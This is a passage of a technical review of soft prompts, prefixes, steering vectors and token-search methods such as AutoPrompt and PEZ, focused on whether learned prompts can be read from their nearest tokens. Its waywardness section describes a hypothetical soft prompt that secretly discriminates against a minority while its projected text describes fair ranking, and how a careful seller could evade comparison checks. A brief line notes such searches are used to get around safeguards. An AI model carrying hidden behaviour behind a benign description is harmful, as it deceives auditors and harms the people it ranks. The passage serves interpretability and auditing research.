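Li and Liang ranked prefixes above input vectors and input vectors above hard prompts, but they tested only the first comparison. On their restaurant data, GPT-2's BLEU score rose from 48.1 with one input vector to 62.2 with ten. Twenty did no better, and a prefix scored well above them all. They argued that hard prompts can't outscore input vectors because hard prompts have to match the embeddings of real words. But this limit is the score of the best possible vectors, which training may not have found. The gap between input vectors and prefixes also seems to depend on the model, since Lester and colleagues later used input vectors alone to match the performance of fine-tuning on the largest T5.

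Lengthening the prefix adds capacity, but it raised scores only up to 10 positions for the tables and 200 for summarising news. Beyond those lengths, scores fell slightly. The longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did worse on new ones.

The starting values mattered much more when there were few training examples. Random values gave low and erratic scores. Li and Liang did much better when they ran real words through the model and started from the resulting activations. Relevant words such as "summarization" worked slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random values. A prefix that starts this way is at first equivalent to a hard prompt, so anyone can read it. Training then adjusts the vectors at every layer, and usually no input text would produce the result. The starting words don't describe the trained prefix either, since one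 that began as "elephant" can be trained to turn tables into sentences.

Methods for reading soft prompts do not carry over directly to prefixes. For example, the translator that Kongsomjit and colleagues trained takes in a soft prompt in place of token embeddings, but the upper layers of a prefix were not meant to be used as input embeddings.

Steering vectors raise a similar problem. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce at a given layer are isolated points in a continuous space, and steered activations almost surely fall between them. This holds for random vectors and for the usual kind, built by averaging over examples. Even a vector designed to match some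 prompt's activation at one position almost surely fails to match at the next.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that no prompt can reproduce a steered model's internal state exactly. That would be true even of a steering vector at a billionth of its normal strength, whose effect nobody would notice. A prompt might still lead to practically the same answers as steering. Mishra and colleagues warn against assuming that one does just because steering works, which seems right.

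### Why good strings are hard to find

A computer testing a billion strings per second would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years to go through all the ten-token prompts for GPT-2. Gradient descent avoids this exhaustive search for vectors, but a search over tokens has to try out replacements, as Shin and colleagues did.

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a prompt that makes a model perform a task to a given standard is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Their proof constructs a transformer for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle, so it is little evidence of how hard the search is for GPT-2 and film reviews. Gradient descent on soft prompts isn't guaranteed to find the best one either, but in practice it often finds a good one.

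An advantage of having fewer possible prompts is that one that works on the training examples is less likely to have done so by luck. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to guarantee similar performance on new inputs grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, about 94,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure that a ten-token GPT-2 prompt's success rate on new inputs will be within ten percentage points of its rate in training. For ten vectors, the same method gives a number about 1,300 times as large. Yet Kongsomjit and colleagues trained soft prompts of twenty vectors on only 450 examples per task, and these did well on new examples. Counting a vector's bits therefore clearly overstates how much of its freedom to vary is used in training.

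### How many bits a task needs

The labels people want for film reviews, unlike the results of coin tosses, follow a rule that the model has largely learned already, so a prompt may only have to indicate which rule to use. If most useful tasks are like this, prompts made of words need not perform worse than vectors, despite their lower capacity.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this idea measurable. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, given access to the model. Nobody can compute that length, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. They found that 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, could be enough to adapt a language model to tasks such as mathematics or translation. That is tiny compared with the model, but about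 six times what ten GPT-2 Large vectors carry and 7,700 times what ten tokens carry.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Training just 13 numbers enabled an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to solve 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each make 208 bits, about as much as 13 GPT-2 tokens carry. The result shows that a large improvement can fit into very few bits, though not that a 13-token prompt could produce it, because the 13 numbers adjusted the model's weights. Such a small update depended on reinforcement learning, because training on example solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

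Vectors may be more useful for finding a solution than for expressing it. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes training models to reason with noisy mixtures of token embeddings instead of single tokens. The best results came from training with the mixtures and then switching to ordinary tokens.

Fluent text carries less information than arbitrary tokens. At a perplexity of 13, like that of the Kubrick phrase, each token carries about 3.7 bits, so ten tokens carry 37 bits instead of 156. Encoding 208 bits would take about 56 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. We can't tell from this count whether any such paragraph has the same effect on the model as the 13 numbers.

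## Soft prompts held close to a chosen text

If a good soft prompt exists close to every text, people can't learn what a soft prompt does by reading the text nearest to it. Khashabi and colleagues tested for this property, called waywardness, by choosing a text and then training the vectors to perform a task while staying close to that text. The soft prompts still worked with almost any text, including instructions for a different task.

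### A good prompt beside any text

Let $\ell(P)$ be the loss of a soft prompt $P$ on test examples, and let $P^*$ be the best soft prompt of a given length. The hypothesis is that for any text $t$ of that length, there is a soft prompt $\tilde P$ with

$$|\ell(\tilde P) - \ell(P^*)| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde P) = t,$$

where proj stands for nearest-token projection and $\Delta$ is small. The hypothesis doesn't specify how small, so the experiments mostly measure the gap for different models, tasks and prompt lengths.

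To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,D(P, t)$$

Here $D(P, t)$ is the average squared distance between the learned vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text, and $\gamma$ is the weight on that distance. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. With a very large $\gamma$, the vectors become the embeddings of the text, so the soft prompt becomes a hard prompt.

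They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts. Of the texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each text and task, they trained one prompt with the penalty ($\gamma = 0.01$) and one free prompt without it, both starting from the embeddings of the text. Three runs per text and task gave 930 penalised prompts. The last column of the table comes from a smaller experiment with correct descriptions of each task.

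| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, held near irrelevant text | Relative drop | F1 with the text | Relative drop near a true description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
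| TREC (type of answer a question needs) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

The drops are relative, so going from 50.3% to 49.3% on SST-5 counts as a 2% drop. With one SST-5 prompt, the model classified 50.5% of reviews correctly, about the same as with the average free prompt, though the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. TREC is the exception on readability, because about one word in seven was wrong. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts for TREC are harder to learn.

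When the projected text contained a wrong word, the word sometimes came from the task. In SST-5 prompts, "terrible", one of the five grades, replaced "passive" in a sentence about sheep and also appeared in the middle of the C++ code. "Category" appeared in a prompt for news topics. These words resemble the label words that Lester and colleagues found near their vectors. But "Messi" and "GoPro" appeared too, and other prompts for the same tasks matched their texts perfectly and had similar task accuracy, so a reader couldn't rely on these clues.

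The kind of text also made some difference. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy fell by 0.6% when the soft prompt was kept near a random sentence and by 2.2% when it was kept near an instruction for another task. A nearby instruction may pull the model slightly towards the wrong task. If so, the text near a soft prompt has some influence on the prompt, but far too little to reveal what the prompt does.

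Khashabi and colleagues then varied the penalty, the length of the prompt and the size of the model:

- Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.03 made the projected text more accurate and the classifications less so. The exchange was cheap, since F1 could get close to 100% for less than a 1% drop in accuracy.
- Prompts of four tokens were hard to disguise. Their F1 stayed below 60%, so roughly half the words were wrong. From about 14 tokens upwards, the projection was nearly perfect and accuracy hardly suffered. A short prompt has less capacity, so each of its vectors probably has to move further from its token to do the task.
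- On SST-2, the drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

### Staying near a true description

Khashabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five correct descriptions of each task. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for irrelevant texts. If the text near a soft prompt mattered, staying near a correct description should have reduced accuracy less than staying near C++ code. The researchers concluded that soft prompts don't relate to the task through the text they project to.

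There were only five descriptions per task, and Subj accounts for more than half of the total drop. Without Subj, the drop was slightly smaller for true descriptions than for irrelevant texts (about 1.0% against 1.4%). Comparing drops also hides any advantage that the free prompt gets from starting at a good description. On AGNews, free prompts that started from true descriptions reached 91.8%, against 88.1% for those that started from irrelevant texts. The penalised prompts kept most of this lead (90.4% against 87.3%), although the texts may also have differed in length. On the other tasks, the difference was mostly smaller or reversed, and averaged over all five tasks, the two kinds of penalised prompt were within half a point of each other. The conclusion therefore seems right on the whole, though a true description may have helped on AGNews.

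### Why the nearest token does not settle the behaviour

Khashabi and colleagues' explanation has two premises. The first is that each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Suppose a token's embedding is at distance $d$ from the closest other embedding. Any vector less than $d/2$ from the token's embedding is more than $d/2$ from every other embedding, so that token is its nearest one. This is true for any measure of distance.

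The proof doesn't strictly cover their experiments, because they picked the token with the highest dot product, which isn't a distance. With dot products, a token whose embedding lies inside the cloud formed by the others may have no region, because some other embedding always gives a higher product. If a token does have a region, it is infinitely long, since doubling a vector doesn't change which token has the highest product. The high F1 scores suggest that nearly all the words in their texts did have a region.

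The second premise is that a deep network can behave very differently at different points within one region. Otherwise, vectors with the same nearest token would all do the same thing, and sharing that token would be harmless. Khashabi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that deeper networks can respond to their inputs in more complicated ways, and a soft prompt enters before the first layer, so it passes through all of them. They also found that waywardness reduced performance less in larger models. This evidence is indirect, because the larger GPT-2 models have longer embeddings as well as more layers.

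A two-dimensional example shows how the premises work together. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and a soft prompt is a single vector $(x, y)$. The model ignores $x$. It multiplies $y$ by 1 if a review is positive and by −1 if it is negative, then answers "positive" if the result is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The prompt $(1, 0.4)$ then labels every review correctly, and $(1, -0.4)$ labels every review wrongly. Both prompts are 0.4 away from the first token and about 2.04 away from the second, so the first token is the nearest to both. Since that token has $y = 0$, using it as the prompt gives a result of zero for every review, which favors neither answer.

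If the vocabulary also had a third token at $(0, 1)$, that token would be a perfect hard prompt for this model, but the nearest token to $(1, 0.4)$ would still be $(1, 0)$. Projection can therefore produce a useless text even when a good one exists.

A penalty for distance doesn't solve the problem in this example. Say the model gives the right label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10y})$. With $x$ fixed at 1, training then minimises

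$$\log(1+e^{-10y}) + \gamma y^2.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the best value of $y$ is about 0.28, which gives the right label a probability of 94%. With $\gamma = 10$ it is about 0.12, and the probability falls to 76%. Accuracy stays at 100%, though, because it depends only on which label is more likely, and that is still the right one. This may partly explain why the penalty lowered GPT-2's accuracy so little.

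Later work on image models supports the second premise more directly. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained a vector to stand for a new word, such as the name of a particular object. They used one model that draws pictures (Stable Diffusion 2.1), one that finds objects in pictures and one that classifies pictures. Instead of a penalty they set a hard limit. If $w$ is an existing word, called the anchor, the vector $v$ had to satisfy

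$$\lVert v - E(w)\rVert \le \delta \cdot \min_{w' \neq w}\lVert E(w') - E(w)\rVert.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$, this is the ball of radius $d/2$ from the proof, where the anchor has to be the nearest word. They trained 4,800 vectors for 40 objects, using ten anchors and four values of $\delta$. Performance levelled off at $\delta = 0.5$, so leaving the anchor's region brought no further benefit. Unrelated anchors worked as well as related ones. For example, one vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

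Trabucco and colleagues also looked at where in the network the change happens. They trained a vector to make Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero while keeping it close to the vector for "strawberry". When they used only the early layers of the network that encodes the prompt, Stable Diffusion drew strawberries, and with all 24 layers it drew a sombrero. The early layers evidently processed the vector much like its nearest word, and the later layers turned the result into something else. This fits the claim that depth makes waywardness possible, although naming an object for an image model is simpler than the tasks people give language models.

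Trabucco and colleagues also built linear maps that convert one model's embeddings into another's. Embeddings of ordinary words usually still worked after conversion, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. The maps alone probably don't explain this loss, because the models arrange words in similar ways. Trabucco and colleagues compare the vectors to adversarial attacks, which exploit peculiarities of a particular model.

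### The accuracy belongs to the vectors

Khashabi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the penalised vectors but give none for the projected texts, so we don't know how much of the gain those texts retain. There is no reason to expect GPT-2 to grade film reviews better after reading a line of C++ code. The experiment shows that effective vectors exist near arbitrary texts, not that the texts themselves are effective prompts.

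This makes crude cases of waywardness easy to catch. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The soft prompt discriminates against a minority, but its nearest tokens describe a fair ranking, and the company shows customers this description. A customer could run the description as a prompt and compare its rankings with those of the soft prompt. If the description were unrelated to what the soft prompt does, the difference would be obvious after a few applications.

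A more careful seller could pick a description that ranks applications well and train vectors close to it that rank them the same way, except for members of the minority. The description and the vectors would agree on most applications, so comparing them would reveal the problem only if the comparison included enough people from that minority. Khashabi and colleagues didn't train such a prompt, but their results make it plausible that one exists, because training vectors to depart from a nearby text occasionally requires less change than training them to ignore it altogether.

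The same distinction matters to anyone who tries to learn a readable prompt by gradient descent. Khashabi and colleagues consider an objective that multiplies usefulness by readability:

$$\max_P\; \Pr(\text{data} \mid P) \times \Pr(\mathrm{proj}(P))$$

The first factor is high if the vectors do the task, and the second is high if their projection is ordinary language. Both can be high even when the projected text is irrelevant, because neither factor tests whether the text itself does the task. Adding a fluency penalty would only make the irrelevant text more fluent. To avoid this, both factors have to score the same object, for example by running the model on the projected text during training.

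### Soft prompts that nobody disguised

Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts to be misleading, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces such prompts, or whether the nearest tokens of an ordinary soft prompt are informative.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing soft prompts directly with text may therefore be misleading. This problem differs from waywardness, in which a prompt lies close to a text unrelated to its task. A prompt far from all language still has a nearest token, but only because some token has to be nearest.

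*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives a clear example of the second problem. It describes training four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, respond as if its prompt contained "Be concise." The trained vectors removed 97% of the KL divergence between the model's responses with and without that instruction. The tokens nearest to them were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, meaning "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became".

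The nearest tokens all had cosine similarities of about 0.09 to the vectors. Gemma has about 262,000 tokens, and each embedding has 2,560 numbers. If the embeddings pointed in random directions, the closest one to a given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. Real embeddings aren't random, but the comparison suggests that "London" was nearest by chance. As with the third token in the two-dimensional example, projection failed to find a short English text that had the same effect.

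How far such a prompt moves the model's activations from those of normal text seems to depend on the prompt. The same experiments measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of recurring features. In the middle of the model, its error on the "Be concise." vectors was roughly fifty times its error on random tokens. A prompt that made the model answer in Spanish produced activations much closer to normal. Training the vectors inside sentences such as "Be ___." reduced the error, and the model could then describe what they did. This suggests that asking the model may be a better way to read a soft prompt than projecting it.

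*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports four ten-vector prompts that made a small Qwen model add or multiply numbers with 86% to 100% accuracy. These prompts look more like waywardness, although nobody tried to cause it. All forty vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, at a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the projected text was identical for addition and multiplication. The paper's explanation is that lightly trained prompts happen to sit in that part of the embedding space.

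Nearest tokens sometimes keep part of a soft prompt's gain, though. In the same work, a larger Qwen model learned to find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs, from ten examples per dataset. The learned prompt was one to three vectors placed between the image and the question. Replacing each vector with its nearest token kept about 33% of the gain on six datasets, but made the model worse than with no prompt on two others. Across all nine datasets, the tokens kept 24% of the gain. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, say that projecting a soft prompt loses the whole gain.

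Even the 33% figure is little evidence of how readable the vectors were. They had started as copies of the embedding for a space character, and their nearest tokens stayed close to it, so the text did not describe aerial photographs. The comparison also lacks a control with a plain space or a random token in the same position, either of which might have helped just as much. On two of the six datasets, the improvement was smaller than the one-point difference that the paper treats as a tie.

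The evidence on ordinary prompts is patchy and comes mostly from small models and a few tasks. It still supports Khashabi and colleagues' practical conclusion, because in each of these cases the nearest tokens failed to describe the task even though no one was trying to mislead.

### Staying close to text to avoid overfitting

Closeness to a text can be useful even if it doesn't make a prompt readable. In *LASP*, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2022) worked with CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors that can be compared with each other. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a dog". Replacing "a photo of a" with four learned vectors raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 69.3% to 82.7% on the classes used in training. On other classes from the same datasets, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 63.2% because the learned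 vectors had become too specialised.

Bulat and Tzimiropoulos added a second loss that uses no pictures. CLIP's text encoder processes the learned prompt followed by a class name, such as "dog", and produces a vector $r$. It also processes $K$ hand-written prompts with every class name, which gives the vectors $h_{c,k}$ for class $c$ and prompt $k$. Training then maximises the probability of matching $r$ to the right class $y$:

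$$\Pr(y \mid r) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(\cos(h_{y,k}, r)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(h_{c,k}, r)/\tau)}$$

Here the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. With 34 hand-written prompts, this loss raised accuracy on the new classes from 63.2% to 71.5%, so the learned prompt regained most of the generality of ordinary text. Accuracy on the trained classes fell only from 82.7% to 81.3%.

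On three datasets, most of the improvement on new classes did not depend on the wording of that text. Bulat and Tzimiropoulos replaced the hand-written prompts with grammatical nonsense followed by the class name, and still got between 61% and 96% of the improvement. The benefit probably comes mainly from keeping class names such as "dog" and "cat" distinguishable when they follow the learned vectors, which nonsense can also do. Minimising the squared distance between $r$ and the hand-written prompts' vectors helped much less, reaching 65.8% accuracy on new classes.

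The loss in this method compares vectors at the text encoder's output, so it doesn't directly make the projected soft prompt resemble hand-written prompts, although Patel and colleagues describe the method that way. An encoder can produce much the same output from vectors whose nearest words are completely different, as Trabucco and colleagues showed with the strawberry and the sombrero.

### Mixtures of tokens

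Several tokens might describe a learned vector better than one. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, proposed describing each vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings. A vector for film reviews might be described as 0.87 of "something" plus small amounts of "those" and "horror".

Their hypothesis is that some weighted sum of token embeddings always lies at least as close to the vector as the nearest token does. This is trivially true, because the nearest token with a weight of 1 is itself such a sum. An exact match usually exists too. BERT, the model they used, has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. If the embeddings span the space, any vector, even a random one, can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. So the existence of such a sum is no evidence that a soft prompt is made of words.

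To choose among the mixtures, Ju and colleagues ruled out negative weights, favoured mixtures with few tokens, and used only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data. They also minimised the distance between the mixture and the vector, together with a second loss that favours tokens that make BERT give similar answers to those it gives with the soft prompt.

They tested this on soft prompts of three vectors, trained on 100 examples per label:

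| Accuracy | SST-2 | IMDB (film reviews) | Amazon (product reviews) | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 78.4% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 86.5% |
| Nearest token for each vector | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Mixture of tokens | 75.2% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 74.2% |

On the first three tasks, which have two labels each, the nearest tokens did no better than guessing. The mixtures kept between 70% and 89% of the gain over a 50% baseline, yet they were hardly any closer to the vectors. On SST-2, the average squared distance was 0.0025 for the mixtures and 0.0026 for the nearest tokens. The direction in which a substitute differs from the vector evidently matters much more than its distance, as the two-dimensional example also suggests.

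Much of this success may come from the second loss, which selects tokens by their effect on the task. Such tokens could be useful without being part of what the vector encodes. Ju and colleagues also trained mixtures directly on the tasks, with no soft prompt to interpret, and these often did as well as the soft prompts when there were few examples. A mixture that performs well could therefore be a new solution to the task rather than an interpretation of the soft prompt.

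A better test uses prompts whose contents are already known. Ju and colleagues built three prompts from the exact embeddings of nine real words and tried to recover the words. In six cases the right word received more than 20% of the weight. For "exactly" and "drama", near-synonyms such as "completely" and "film" received more than 20% instead. "Cat" received only 1.3%. The researchers explain that "cat" doesn't help with film reviews, so the second loss gave no guidance. This failure is a problem for anyone inspecting a soft prompt, because they especially want to find content unrelated to the stated task.

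The mixtures did lead to a correct prediction. Those for SST-2 contained words such as "taste" and "quality", which suggested that the soft prompt made BERT judge how good anything was, whether or not it was a film. Ju and colleagues added a sentence about delicious food to negative reviews and one about unpalatable food to positive reviews. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%, and from 86.9% to 2.5% for a soft prompt trained on the full dataset. But a strongly worded sentence with the opposite sentiment might confuse many classifiers, and all three sentences they tried contained words from the mixtures. Without a comparison sentence that avoided those words, it is hard to say how much the mixtures contributed to the discovery.

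Mixtures can also move between models, because the same weights can be applied to another model's embeddings. Ju and colleagues transferred their mixtures from BERT to three other models on four tasks. In 8 of the 12 cases, the mixtures beat both the nearest tokens and the text prompts they were compared with, including hand-written ones. On SST-2, they lost to text prompts generated by another language model. The transfer requires access to the new model's embeddings, because a text box accepts only whole tokens, not 0.87 of "something". Rounding each mixture to the token with the largest weight would again limit each vector to one token.

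## Restricting the search to real tokens

Rounding each vector of a finished soft prompt to its nearest token usually destroys most of the gain, as it did in the tests by Ju and colleagues. Searches that use real tokens from the start keep more of the gain, and the prompts they find can be given to any model that accepts text, but those prompts are often still unreadable.

### Why rounding at the end fails

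Training adjusts the vectors of a soft prompt together, but projection rounds each one separately to the nearest token. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, represented by the numbers 0 and 1, and a prompt of five vectors works perfectly if the vectors add up to 2. Training might set all five to 0.4. The nearest token to 0.4 is 0, so rounding gives five zeros, which add up to 0. A hard prompt of two ones and three zeros would work perfectly, but rounding each vector separately can't find it.

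Almost all of a soft prompt's effect can come from small differences between its vectors and real tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured how far their mathematics prompt moved a frozen model's predictions towards those of a version improved by reinforcement learning. The trained prompt closed 86.8% of the gap in KL divergence, while the random tokens it started from closed 2%. Yet training had hardly changed the vectors' direction (their cosine similarity with the starting tokens was 0.999), so projecting them onto real tokens would bring back most of the starting prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the projected prompt, but it would presumably do about as badly as the starting one.

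*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason. Token embeddings are trained to predict text in general, so each one tends to carry far less information about a particular task than a vector trained for that task.

Projection seems to work better when a vector has to stand for a single thing. In one experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the question did not name the object that the model had to find, so the trained vectors had to supply it. The pieces of images whose vectors in the model were closest to the trained ones showed that object. When the question named the object, the closest pieces did not show it.

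### Swapping one token at a time

AutoPrompt, the search that Shin and colleagues used for film reviews, never leaves the vocabulary. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$ and $w$ the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimated change in the log-probability of the right label $y$ is

$$(w - e_j)^\top\, \nabla_{e_j} \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the whole input, including the prompt. Because $e_j$ is the same for every candidate, the dot product of $w$ and the gradient is enough to rank the vocabulary. The expensive part is running the model on the best candidates. Trying out different settings for the film-review search took two days on eight graphics cards.

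Shin and colleagues also used suffixes from this search to find out which facts BERT had stored. To test whether BERT knew what kind of music someone plays, they put a few tokens after the person's name and had it fill in a blank. For the musician Hall Overton, the input was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto" followed by the blank. Across 41 kinds of fact, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with searched suffixes, 31.1% with hand-written prompts, and 34.1% with the best single prompts from earlier work that had collected and paraphrased sentences automatically.

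The results behind these averages vary widely. For music genres, the hand-written prompt "plays … music" got under 1% right and the suffix got 55%. For capitals, "is the capital of" got 74% and the suffix only 40%, perhaps because there were only 310 training examples. Some of the successes may have little to do with stored facts. To keep the search from putting common answers in the prompt, Shin and colleagues barred it from using proper nouns or any answer that appears in the training data. But they concede that when one answer dominates the training data, the search often just makes that answer more likely.

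The suffixes were partly readable. The one for a player's position in a team contained "striker", "baseman" and "defensive", so a reader could guess that it concerned sport. RoBERTa's suffixes had more irrelevant words. Shin and colleagues give the example of "Trump" in the suffix for musical instruments, though that might be the start of "trumpet".

Researchers have since used similar searches for other purposes, from imitating a steering vector to getting around a model's safeguards.

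### Projecting during training

Gradient descent would be cheaper, because it doesn't have to test candidates one by one. The simplest way to combine it with real tokens is to project the prompt $P$ after every training step:

$$P \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(P - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(P)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Projection can undo the step. Suppose there are again two tokens, at 0 and 1, the prompt is a single number $x$, and the loss is $(x-1)^2$. Starting from 0, the gradient is −2, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the step leads to 0.2. Projection returns this to 0. The next step repeats this, so the search never reaches 1, even though every gradient step points towards it.

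Larger steps can escape, but they may also jump past good tokens. Wen and colleagues report that methods of this kind stall unless someone tunes the step size carefully for each model. Their own method, PEZ (from "Hard Prompts made EaZy"), keeps a continuous copy of the prompt alongside the tokens:

1. Set the continuous copy $P$ to the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Project $P$ to the nearest tokens, which gives $P'$.
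3. Run the model with $P'$ on a batch of training examples and compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy: $P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then project $P$ once more and return the tokens.

In the example with two tokens, the continuous copy moves from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.4, while $P'$ stays at 0. The next step takes the copy to 0.6, where the nearest token is 1, so $P'$ becomes 1. The gradient there is zero, so the search stops. The small steps add up because projection no longer erases them.

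Wen and colleagues took this idea from networks whose weights are limited to a few values, such as −1 and 1. Training those networks with a continuous copy also gives better results than rounding after every step. PEZ computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another, so a step can make the prompt worse. But it avoids the problem Khashabi and colleagues found in objectives that score vectors and text separately. PEZ's loss always comes from running the model on real tokens, so a low loss means the text itself does the task.

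### How much of the gain PEZ keeps

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on GPT-2 Large in 2023. "No prompt" in the table means the model saw only the text and a short template, such as "It was" followed by a blank.

| Task | Training examples | No prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | full dataset | 80.84% | 88.05% | 93.35% | 58% |
| AGNews | full dataset | 58.34% | 76.94% | 92.76% | 54% |
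| AGNews | four per class | 58.34% | 74.15% | 79.93% | 73% |
| AGNews | two per class | 58.34% | 70.93% | 74.92% | 76% |

PEZ kept more of the gain when there were few examples, but only because soft prompts got much worse. Going from the full AGNews dataset to two examples per class lowered the soft prompt's score by about 18 points and PEZ's by only 6. This would be expected if a soft prompt's extra freedom is useful only when there is enough data to determine how to use it. The comparison is rough, because the prompts trained on a few examples had three tokens after the text, while those trained on the full dataset had ten before it.

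PEZ's advantage over simpler searches was small. On SST-2, projecting after every step reached 87.56%, and the method of Shi and colleagues, which adds noise and a fluency penalty, reached 88.33%. On AGNews, PEZ led both by about two points. So stalling probably doesn't explain most of the missing gain, though all these methods may miss the best strings. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) found a similar gap on a different task, getting a model to produce chosen next-token probabilities. Soft prompts generally came closer to the target than hard prompts.

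The PEZ prompts weren't good English. One for film reviews was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." A reader could tell that it concerns opinions about films, but not what the model does with a review. Some of the three-token prompts for news were clearer, such as "BBC", "Brian blog," and "Blog Revolution analyze". Wen and colleagues suggest that these prompts treat the text as coming from a blog. But they were picked from the best of 100 runs, and many of the other prompts made no sense.

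Rakotonirina and colleagues note that newer models follow ordinary instructions well enough to make the original purpose of such strings, improving accuracy, "somewhat obsolete". The strings remain more relevant as evidence of how words relate to effects.

### Moving a string to another model

A soft prompt trained for GPT-2 Large doesn't even fit into GPT-2 XL, whose embeddings are longer. Wen and colleagues took the five best PEZ prompts for film reviews and entered them into four other models:

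| Model | No prompt | With the PEZ prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (source) | 80.84% | 88.05% |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.85% | 79.72% |
| T5-LM-XL | 52.75% | 63.30% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 72.48% | 77.18% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights | 58.72% | 72.39% |

The prompts raised every model's score by 5 to 14 points, but none of the larger models reached the 80.84% that GPT-2 Large achieved with no prompt. The biggest gains came on the two models that had scored close to chance without a prompt, and a hand-written instruction might have helped those models just as much.

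Experiments with pictures allow a fairer comparison, because soft prompts can also be transferred between the models involved. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a text whose CLIP vector resembled that of a given picture. They then gave the text to Stable Diffusion, which shares a text encoder with their version of CLIP, and used a larger CLIP model to compare the new picture with the original. On pictures from the web, the average similarity was 0.697 with eight PEZ tokens. It was only 0.408 with eight soft vectors, even though these could be adjusted far more freely to match the original picture's CLIP vector. The optimization had presumably fitted the soft vectors to details of CLIP's comparison that are useless for drawing, and requiring real tokens prevented most of this.

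Strings of real tokens could still overfit. Longer strings matched the picture's CLIP vector more closely, but strings of 16 tokens produced the best new pictures. The strings were partly readable, with words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" among fragments and emojis. Joining a string for painted horses on a beach to one for a sunset in a forest produced a picture with elements of both.

### Strings that imitate ordinary prompts

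PEZ looks for a string that does a task well. Melamed and colleagues looked for one that makes a model behave as it does with a particular English prompt, and called such a string an evil twin. They took 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, and had a model called Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. They then searched for the prompt $p$ under which the responses $d_1,\dots,d_n$ were most probable:

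$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(d_i \mid p)$$

This is the same as minimising the estimated KL divergence from the original prompt, because the original prompt's log-probabilities don't depend on $p$. The search swapped tokens much as AutoPrompt does. The researchers compared the resulting strings with prompts GPT-4 suggested, such as a question about aerating garden soil.

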